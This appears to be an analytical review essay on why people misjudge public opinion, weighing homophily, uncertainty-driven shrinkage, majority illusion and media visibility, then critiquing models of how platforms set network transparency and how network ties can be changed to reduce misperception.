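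Between 79 and 88 per cent of respondents underestimated support, depending on the question. Averaged over the questions, very conservative respondents guessed 33 points too low and very liberal ones 22 points too low. Homophily would lead us to expect the difference between the two groups, but not the liberals' underestimate, because liberals with like-minded friends should *over*estimate support.

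Opponents' closed circles can't by themselves explain why the mean estimate of support for the carbon tax is 37 per cent when actual support is 67 per cent. If every opponent believed that nobody supported the tax and every supporter estimated correctly, the mean would still be about 45 per cent, so supporters must also guess too low.

In *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) worked out what kind of network would make people underestimate support for climate policy. In both of their models, people estimate support from their own opinion and those of their contacts. One is a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a tie between two people depends only on which side each is on. The population of 300 was a simple case of this model. In it, supporters underestimate support only if they are less likely to be tied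 to a given supporter than to a given opponent.

The mean estimate could be 37 per cent, for example, if opponents were six times as likely to have a tie with a given opponent as with a given supporter, which would lead them to estimate support at about 25 per cent. Supporters would then have to estimate it at about 43 per cent, which would happen if they were little more than a third as likely to have a tie with a given supporter as with a given opponent.

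In their other model, the network grows by preferential attachment, so members who already have many ties attract more and some become hubs. In this model too, supporters guess too low only if they prefer ties with opponents. Landgren and colleagues took the misperception in the survey to be 25 to 30 points. When they varied each side's homophily over its whole range, misperception was that large in about 6 per cent of the combinations with preferential attachment and 3 per cent in the block model.

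Those percentages aren't the probability that homophily is the cause, because there is no reason to assume every combination is equally likely. The 3 per cent also depends on the value chosen for the chance of a tie between the two sides. It is more telling that all the matching combinations require supporters of climate policy to seek out opponents, which hardly anyone believes they do. Evidence on whether one side keeps to itself more than the other is mixed. Some studies find conservatives more clustered online, but a recent one finds Democrats more isolated both online and offline.

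The polls may overstate support. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* (2021) reports list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so they can admit to unpopular views. If some respondents hide their doubts from pollsters, true support is below 67 per cent and people's estimates of it are less wrong than they look. But doubting climate change isn't the same as opposing a carbon tax, and hidden opposition would have to reach 30 points to close the gap between the polls and the estimates.

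### Pulling guesses towards the middle

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on networks. They attribute errors about the size of groups to how people handle uncertainty. Someone unsure of a proportion moves their answer towards what they expected beforehand, just as a doctor with an unreliable test result also considers how common the disease is. This is sensible, but it makes people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones.

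Landgren and colleagues added this to their models with a formula that is easiest to read in odds, the share of supporters divided by the share of opponents:

$$\text{odds in the estimate} = \delta^{\,1-\gamma} \times (\text{odds in the sample})^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the odds the person expected beforehand, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much they trust their sample. With $\gamma = 1$ they report the sample unchanged. If $\gamma$ is a half and the person expected an even split, a sample with 67 per cent support has odds of about 2, the estimate has odds of about 1.4, and they report 59 per cent.

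In 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans to estimate the size of 43 groups, and some of their estimates were far off. On average, respondents thought 21 per cent of adults were transgender, when the true figure is 0.6 per cent. Homophily would cause the opposite error, because it would make most people meet too few members of a small group. Unequal degree could explain the estimate only if transgender people had about 44 times as many ties as others. The formula fits the estimates much better. With an accurate sample, a prior expectation of an even split and $\gamma$ set to a quarter, it gives the figures in the third column.

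| Group | True share | Estimate from the formula | Mean estimate in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender adults | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Gay and lesbian adults | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual adults | 4% | 31% | 29% |
| Supporters of a carbon tax | 67% | 54% | 37% |
| Supporters of renewables on public land | 80% | 59% | 43% |

A single value of $\gamma$, fitted to the first three rows, reproduces all three estimates to within two points. No value works for the climate policies, because pulling a guess from 67 towards 50 per cent cannot bring it down to 37.

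To arrive at such low estimates, people must have expected only minority support. If everyone had an accurate sample and $\gamma$ were a half, they would need to have expected support of about 15 per cent. Sparkman and colleagues raise the possibility that people's idea of public opinion dates from decades ago, which could explain such a low expectation. But Landgren and colleagues warn that this argument could be circular, because the best evidence that people expect low support is their low estimates, which are what it is meant to explain. In their models, even with a somewhat pessimistic expectation, the average error exceeded 20 points only when supporters preferred opponents as contacts.

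Other experiments have also produced estimates of a minority above 50 per cent, which are hard for the theory to explain. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, describe experiments in which 45 per cent of the faces shown were Black and participants put the share significantly above 50 per cent. If people expect a minority to be under half, moving their estimates towards that expectation can't produce such an answer. Kardosh and Sklar think that members of a minority attract more attention and stay in memory longer. They also found that participants overestimated a 25 per cent minority more when its faces were Black than when they were white.

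That result had already drawn a dispute over whether social knowledge adds anything. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) noted in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Social ties can't explain the error about marbles, and the participants in all these experiments saw the whole display, so some of the error about groups would persist even in a network that gave everyone a perfect sample.

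Estimates of support for climate policy bunched around 25 and 50 per cent, which suggests that many people were not making a careful calculation. If half the respondents answered 25 and half answered 50, the mean would be 37.5, even though nobody gave that answer. People who pick a round number because they have little idea may be reporting neither a sample of their friends nor a weighted average.

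### Who is easiest to see

Landgren and colleagues also made opponents more visible. They took a network with hubs in which both sides were equally homophilous, turned the best-connected supporter into an opponent and the least-connected opponent into a supporter, and repeated this up to 300 times. Since a member of the network can stand for a news outlet as well as a person, they treat the change as a model of media bias. The table shows the support people perceive in networks of 1,000 members, where each newcomer forms five ties and two thirds of members support the policy. Homophily of 0.5 again means no preference.

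| Homophily of supporters | Homophily of opponents | Swaps | Supporters' estimate | Opponents' estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 85% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 31% | 40% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 50 | 57% | 35% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 100 | 44% | 38% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 200 | 32% | 45% | 36% |

Equal homophily alone makes the population overestimate support slightly. When supporters prefer opponents, the mean guess falls far enough, but supporters guess lower than opponents, the opposite of the survey result. After 100 swaps, the mean is near the observed range, and both sides guess too low, opponents more so. This is the best match in the table, but it requires nearly a third of all opponents to take over the positions of the best-connected supporters. Another 100 swaps bring the mean down to the carbon tax figure but make supporters guess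 lower than opponents again.

The mechanism is the majority illusion. Opponents of climate policy become hubs, so nearly everybody sees a disproportionate number of them. Landgren and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against homophily as the explanation, but not against the network. The network explanation requires opponents to be much easier to see than supporters.

It is unclear whether news coverage contributes to this misperception. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American newspapers gave doubters of climate science far more space than their share among scientists, but later work found that this had faded outside a few right-leaning outlets. Landgren and others found that television coverage of climate policy was overwhelmingly positive on CNN and overwhelmingly critical on Fox News, with no clear tilt overall compared with public opinion. In Sparkman and colleagues' survey, regular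 users of every kind of outlet underestimated public support for climate policy by 25 to 30 points. Fox News viewers were less accurate, but people choose their news, so watching Fox may not be the cause.

Supporters could also be hard to see because they keep quiet. If people's contacts were a perfect sample of the country but supporters made their view known only 29 per cent as often as opponents, everybody would see 37 per cent support. This silence could sustain itself, since people who think they are outnumbered are less willing to talk. Nobody has measured silence on that scale, but it would distort the picture for both supporters and opponents.

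Local surroundings seem to matter little. Sparkman and colleagues found an average error of 25.5 points in the states that voted most heavily for Biden in 2020 and 28.1 in those that voted most heavily for Trump. Respondents were no better at estimating opinion in their own state than in the country as a whole. But a state is only a rough proxy for someone's circle of friends, so the circle itself could have a larger effect.

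### Rich and poor neighbours

Incomes seem a better case for network explanations, because people live and work among others of similar income, and each income group should err in its own direction. In simulations where income homophily is the only distortion, people perceive about as much inequality as survey respondents do in 32 rich countries. Mijs and Usmani (2024), in *How Segregation Ruins Inference*, reproduced the basic result and extended it to beliefs about causes, because people whose contacts all share their circumstances have little chance of seeing what difference those circumstances make.

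People also tend to place their own income near the middle. Mayerhoffer and Schulz (2023) derive this from homophily, since people whose contacts earn about as much as they do will look average among those contacts. Mayerhoffer and Schulz also find that people's beliefs about the mean income combine the true mean with the mean among their contacts, much like the beliefs of those in Frick and colleagues' model who give some weight to the truth.

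But uncertainty has the same effect, because people who are unsure guess closer to the middle. Someone richer than 90 per cent of the population, if unsure of their rank, will name one closer to 50. A model that reproduces national averages therefore can't show which of the two is responsible. That would require knowing whether, among equally confident people, those with more mixed social circles place themselves more accurately.

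In an online experiment described in the magazine Nautilus, researchers from the Santa Fe Institute and the London School of Economics assigned 1,440 Americans to be rich or poor, showed each of them eight members of their group, and had them vote on tax rates. Votes for redistribution were lowest when people saw only others of similar wealth, and highest when the rich were the most visible. Because wealth was assigned at random and the researchers chose whom each person saw, neither earlier beliefs nor the choice of friends can explain the difference. The experiment shows that the sample of people someone sees can change their vote, but not how much of the misperception outside the experiment comes from such samples.

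### What a survey would have to measure

Sparkman and colleagues asked respondents about their estimates, news habits and personal characteristics, but not about their friends' opinions. They also didn't report respondents' own views of each policy, so even the statement that opponents err more than supporters is based on party and ideology. Without those answers, we can't tell how a respondent arrived at an estimate of 37 per cent. One person may have friends of whom 37 per cent support the tax and assume they are typical. Another may have expected 15 per cent support, then raised that estimate partway towards the 67 per cent support among their friends.

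The formula for uncertain guesses suggests how to tell them apart. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

$$\ln(\text{odds in the estimate}) = \gamma \ln(\text{odds among contacts}) + (1-\gamma)\ln\delta.$$

If people assume the population looks like their contacts, the slope is 1 and the line passes through zero, and if they ignore their contacts, the slope is 0. A researcher who knew the composition of each respondent's circle could estimate both the slope and the expectation $\delta$ from the same answers, instead of assuming one to find the other.

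Researchers have to learn the composition of a respondent's contacts from the contacts themselves. If respondents misjudged their friends at random, the line would look flatter than it is, and the researcher would mistake poor measurement for caution. If they assumed that their friends agreed with them, it would look steeper. Breza and colleagues' study of villagers in Karnataka shows that such a check is possible for ties. For opinions, researchers would have to poll the people each respondent names, asking what they think and whether they have ever told the respondent.

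The survey would also need to record respondents' own opinions and their confidence. If supporters and opponents with identical social circles still give different estimates, the difference comes from projecting their own views onto others, not from the network. If the slope is lower among people who are unsure, uncertainty contributes to the error. And if the same people misjudge the share of blue marbles in a picture by as much as they misjudge the share of a similarly sized group in the population, their contacts explain little of the error.

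## What follows from widening or narrowing the view

Platforms, employers and regulators often decide how much of a population people can see. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore ask how a planner should set transparency, $p$, for example by recommending more varied contacts or changing who meets whom. The planner changes only what people believe about the players below them, not the payoffs or how deeply anyone reasons.

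### More effort from a narrower view

The Escalation Principle applies to games with strategic complements in which deeper reasoners do more. In such games, lowering $p$ raises the total amount that people do.

The proof goes level by level, starting from 0. Take two networks that differ only in $p$. Level-0 players don't respond to anyone, and level-1 players think everybody is at level 0, so both do the same in the two networks. A level-2 player in the more opaque network expects to meet more level-1 players and fewer level-0 players. Level-1 players do more than level-0 players, so the level-2 player expects more activity and, because of the complementarity, does more too. A level-3 player does more both because they give more weight to higher-level opponents and because the level-2 players among those opponents do more. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so total activity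 is higher in the more opaque network.

Suppose level-0 players make no effort and everyone else's best effort is 10 plus half the average effort they expect from others. In the population with a mean depth of 1.5, this gives the following efforts.

| Level | Share of population | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 13.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
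| 3 | 13% | 14.1 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 14.6 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| Average | | 9.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

Complete opacity raises total effort by about 13 per cent, and the whole increase comes from the 44 per cent of people at level 2 or above.

Ebrahimi and colleagues sum this up as "Ignorance fuels escalation", but knowledge would fuel it more. Even at $p = 1$, players ignore everyone at their own level and above, who are the people making the most effort. If everyone above level 0 knew the real average, they would all choose 16.4 and the average would be 12.7, higher than at any value of $p$. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Let $q$ be the share of level-0 players and $b$, between 0 and 1, the amount by which a unit of others' effort raises one's own. With Poisson depths and a straight-line response, knowing the average beats complete opacity whenever

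$$(1-b) + bq \ge q^{\,b},$$

which always holds, because a weighted arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean with the same weights. The only other condition is that level-0 players do less than the Nash equilibrium.

The paper's example is a leaderboard on a site such as Kaggle, which runs data-science contests. If strong contestants can see everybody, they notice that most of the others are weak, think the contest is easy and put in less effort. If they see only the people ranked near them, they see close rivals and keep working. Many apps that sort their users into leagues rely on the same idea.

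The leaderboard example is a plausible account of leaderboards but illustrates the model poorly. The contestant's close rivals include people ranked slightly above them, but players in the model never think about anyone above them. A leaderboard also shows results directly, so nobody has to infer them from how deeply others reason. Contests may not have strategic complements throughout, since someone who sees a rival far ahead may give up.

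### The guessing game

The guessing game also has strategic complements, since each player wants to guess higher if others do. But deeper reasoners guess lower, so opacity pushes guesses down. In general, opacity moves players towards what deeper reasoners do, so it raises the total if deeper reasoners do more and lowers it if they do less.

With strategic substitutes, widening or narrowing the view may not shift effort in a consistent direction. Suppose the best effort is 20 *minus* half of what a player expects from others, and level-0 players again make none. Level-1 players choose 20. Lowering $p$ from 1 to near 0 reduces the level-2 choice from 14 to 10 but raises the level-3 choice from 13.7 to 15.

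For coordination games, Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend the widest possible view, which they call the Transparency Reversal. Their planner wants guesses close to the target of two thirds of the average and so minimises the average squared distance from it. That loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{variance of guesses} + \tfrac19\,(\text{average guess})^2.$$

They argue that transparency reduces both parts of the loss, because it brings outlying guesses closer together and lowers the average. In the usual population, with level-0 players counted as guessing 50, the loss does fall, but only one of the two parts decreases.

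| | $p$ near 0 | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 30.3 | 32.3 | 33.5 |
| Variance of guesses | 167 | 115 | 92 |
| One ninth of the squared average | 102 | 116 | 125 |
| Loss | 269 | 231 | 216 |

The average guess rises with transparency, but the conclusion survives because the variance falls by more.

The loss falls mainly because the average rises. The guesses of levels 0 and 1 don't change with $p$, yet these levels account for 44 of the 53 points of improvement, because their guesses are far above the target and the target moves up towards them. If everybody above level 0 knew the real average instead, they would all guess 15.4 and hit the target exactly. The loss would still be 267, almost as bad as under complete opacity, because the target would be further from the level-0 players' 50. A planner who uses this measure would prefer a population whose members slightly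 misjudge one another to one in which everyone above level 0 guesses correctly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also apply the result to financial panics. They suggest that in an opaque market, traders who see their neighbours selling assume those neighbours are better informed and copy them, so the regulator should require disclosure. But disclosure calms a panic only if most traders are not selling. The model can't show whether disclosure would work, because its players choose before they see what anyone else does.

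### Looking for the best $p$

If opacity has both a benefit and a cost, one might expect the best $p$ to lie somewhere in between. Ebrahimi and colleagues give a condition for this. Their planner values the depth that players perceive in others, and pays a cost $c$ for each unit by which $p$ falls short of 1:

$$W(p) = \sum_k f(k)\,m_k(p) - c\,(1-p).$$

Here $m_k(p)$ is the mean depth that a level-$k$ player perceives. As $p$ rises, this perceived mean falls at a rate equal to the variance of the player's belief divided by $p$, so the slope of $W$ is zero where the population's average belief variance equals $cp$. The paper concludes that any best $p$ between 0 and 1 must satisfy this equation.

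That is true, but a point that satisfies it may be the worst choice. For a level-2 player, the perceived mean is $1.5/(p + 1.5)$, and it approaches $1.5/p$ as the player's level rises. Both curves are convex, falling steeply at low $p$ and then flattening out. Each further cut in $p$ therefore brings a larger benefit than the one before, while the cost per cut stays the same. If the first cut is worth making, every later one is too.

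The average over all levels behaves the same way, apart from a barely visible bend near zero. With $c = 0.354$, the equation holds at $p = 0.5$, where $W$ is 0.327. This is a minimum, since $W$ is 0.368 at $p = 1$ and 0.369 near $p = 0$. In this population, the best choice is always full opacity if $c$ is below about 0.355 and full transparency if it is above.

The planner could also set a different $p$ for each level. To find the most responsive players, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each level's response to a change in $p$ by the level number, assuming that deeper reasoners are harder to influence. They expect the best targets to be mid-level players, at about level $\tau/p$, whom they call "the persuadable mass". At $p = 1$ that would be level 1 or 2, but level-1 players don't respond at all, and the response per level is 0.12 at level 2, 0.20 at level 3, 0.24 at level 4 and 0.25 at level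 5, after which it falls. By this measure the most persuadable players are the 1 per cent or so at level 5. At $p = 0.5$ they are at level 7, which fewer than one person in a thousand reaches. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove only that the response per level eventually declines.

They do find a best $p$ in the middle, about 0.54, for a third kind of planner, who wants both a high average and a wide spread of actions, as an organiser of innovation prizes might. The objective is

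$$A\,\hat S^{\alpha}(\hat V + \varepsilon)^{\beta} - c_{\text{info}}\,p^{\rho},$$

where $\hat S$ and $\hat V$ are the average and variance of actions on a normalised scale. This form nearly guarantees an optimum in the middle. In the guessing game the average is lowest when $p$ is near 0 and the variance is lowest at $p = 1$. If both run from 0 to 1 over that range and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, their product is about zero at either end, whatever the exponents.

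The exponents determine where the peak lies. With no cost of transparency and $\beta = 1$, the best $p$ in the usual population is about 0.35 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.5 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.6 for $\alpha = 3$. The figure of 0.54 illustrates what such an objective can produce, but we can learn little from it about prizes.

### Who gains from a clearer view

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transparency made simulated payoffs more equal. They had expected the opposite, because deep reasoners can make better use of transparency. Their simulation had 2,000 players with a mean depth of 1.5 and was repeated 1,000 times. Each player received $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the guess and the target. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same and close to 1 if one person receives everything, fell from about 0.60 in the most opaque networks to about 0.54 at $p = 1$.

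Applying their payoff formula to the expected target shows who gains.

| Level | Share of population | Payoff, $p$ near 0 | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

In the most opaque networks, level-2 players do well by accident, because other players' errors bring the target close to their guess. Transparency cuts their payoff by more than a third and benefits the deepest reasoners most. Inequality falls because more people are near the target, but the bottom 56 per cent gain almost nothing.

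The result also depends on how one measures success. Ebrahimi and colleagues state as a theorem that the Gini coefficient of the squared losses falls as $p$ rises. In this population the coefficient rises, from 0.61 near $p = 0$ to 0.65 at $p = 1$, because transparency removes most of the deep reasoners' losses and leaves the level-0 players with a larger share of what remains. Their payoff formula hides this because it gives almost nothing to a guess either 13 or 30 points from the target.

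### Changing the ties

A planner who knows the network can do more than set one number for everyone. Computer scientists have studied which networks could give most of their members a false picture of the population, and how few changes would prevent this.

Grandi, Kanesh and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, consider a network whose members' opinions are unknown. They ask whether two opinions could be distributed so that at least some chosen share of members, above half, is under majority illusion. This problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem is NP-complete even if no member has more than six ties.

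Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some set of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, and everyone in the network can be misled only if such a set exists. The difficulty comes from the strict definition of the illusion, since under the weaker version, which counts even splits, most members of any network can be misled.

*What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) gives a fast method for detecting the illusion in networks with a few stars and many small communities connected only through them. The method tries every combination of opinions for the stars, lists every possible combination within each community, and looks for a selection that misleads enough people. Its running time rises steeply with the number of stars and the size of the communities, but not with the number of communities.

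They illustrate the illusion with ten people, four of whom hold the minority opinion and all know one another. Each of the other six has only one friend, who is one of the four. Everyone, including the four, sees mostly the minority opinion.

A platform that knows its members' opinions can find out who is under illusion by counting the opinions among each member's neighbours, but it must then decide which ties to change. *Eliminating Majority Illusion is Easy* (Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can quickly find the smallest number of ties to add or remove so that nobody is under illusion. If the platform may only add ties, for example, each misled member of the minority needs a fixed number of new ties to the majority, which greatly narrows the search.

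Finding the smallest change to a network that reduces the illusion to a given share of members is harder than finding the smallest change that eliminates it, because the planner also has to choose whom to leave misled. Grandi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. In their proof, the smallest change frees a group of people who all know one another from the illusion, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem.

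In the network of ten people in which only the hub has the trait, each new tie between two of the other nine removes the illusion for both, so removing it for everyone takes five new ties. Eight of the nine then still see the trait in half of their neighbours, though the true figure is 10 per cent. If they took their neighbours as representative of the population, they would overestimate the trait's frequency by 40 percentage points. Dippel and colleagues also consider a stricter repair that guarantees the majority a chosen share of every neighbourhood. Finding the fewest changes that do this is NP-complete for every fraction except 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

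Another approach is to change people's opinions and leave the ties alone. *Eliminating Majority Illusions* (2025) looks for the smallest number of members who would have to switch, a problem that is hard in general. *Complexity of Eliminating (Majority) Illusion in Directed Networks* (2026) shows that when ties run one way, the problem stays hard on grids but is easy on trees. This is an odd remedy for misperception. In the network of ten, the only change needed is to take the trait away from the one person who has it.

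*Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (Gehlot, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each member's picture is from the true average, rather than only whether the member sees a wrong majority. Each member has an opinion between −1 and 1. The perception gap is the sum, over all members, of the squared difference between the average opinion a member sees, including their own, and the average of the whole network. In the network of ten, with the hub at 1 and everybody else at −1, the gap is 5.76. The five new ties reduce it to 1.83.

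If opinions have nothing to do with who is tied to whom, are independent and have a variance of 1, the expected gap is

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i + 1} - 1,$$

where $d_i$ is member $i$'s number of ties. The twenty people whose ties range from one to four have an expected gap of 6.4, and would have one of 5.7 if each had two ties. This part of the gap comes from chance in small samples, and the index doesn't separate it from systematic bias. Better-connected networks generally have smaller gaps, and a network in which everybody knows everybody has none.

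Gehlot and colleagues then ask which ties a platform should add to shrink the gap most. No fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed multiple of the best one, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. For example, suppose a newcomer has no ties and should get exactly three. The best three friends are those whose opinions add up to a particular total, and choosing numbers from a list to hit a total is a hard problem.

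In practice, a simple rule that always adds the single most helpful tie came very close to the true optimum in networks of 100 members, at least for up to three new ties. Adding 100 ties this way to each of ten larger networks reduced the gap by 35 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from 16 per cent in one of the artificial networks and on the music site LastFM to 70 per cent on Reddit. Recommending people who have many friends in common, as real platforms often do, reduced it by less than 5 per cent in the two networks where this was tried.

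Adding the ties also raised a measure of disagreement in the network, by 5 per cent on average and by 27 per cent on Twitter, presumably because the most useful ties join people with opposing views. The share of members under majority illusion barely changed except on Reddit. The calculations assume that everyone accepts the new contacts and that their opinions stay the same. It would often be simpler to tell the nine people around the hub that one person in ten has the trait.

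### Effort from false beliefs

The Escalation Principle recommends keeping people's view narrow because they will then believe something untrue. Ebrahimi and colleagues themselves describe opaque networks as trapping people in echo chambers, where they compete against "hallucinated" peers. They allow for limits such as privacy rules and fairness requirements by adding them to the planner's problem as costs or restrictions. But the objective in the Escalation Principle is total effort, so neither the false belief nor the extra work counts against the policy.

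The extra effort may do good, as it can in Jackson's model when people benefit from each other's activity. This may be true of contributions to open-source software, but in a contest for a fixed prize the organiser benefits while the contestants as a group work harder for the same money.

Any leaderboard or feed also has to select what it shows, and a list of the people ranked nearest to you may be more useful than a list of thousands. By this argument, a planner who picks a narrow view isn't deceiving anyone, as long as users know what they are looking at. The planner can test whether the effect depends on misleading users by telling them how the selection works. In the Connected Minds model, the extra effort would disappear if players knew $p$ and corrected for it. If a local leaderboard still motivated people who knew how it worked, it would be because they enjoyed a close race, and there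 would be little to object to.

Telling people how their information was selected doesn't ensure that they account for it. Many of Enke's subjects knew exactly how the computer had selected their numbers and ignored it anyway. A platform could disclose its selection rule and claim that users had given informed consent, even though nearly all of the distortion remained.

A planner who wants to maximise total effort may not need the false belief, since publishing the true average can raise the total more. In the example with Poisson depths, publishing it raises the effort of level-1 players from 10 to 16.4, while players at level 3 and above do less than they would in an opaque network. Opacity keeps its advantage only if the planner cares mainly about the best entries, as the organiser of a contest with a few large prizes does, because the false belief then makes the deepest reasoners work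 hardest, and theirs is the effort the organiser most wants.
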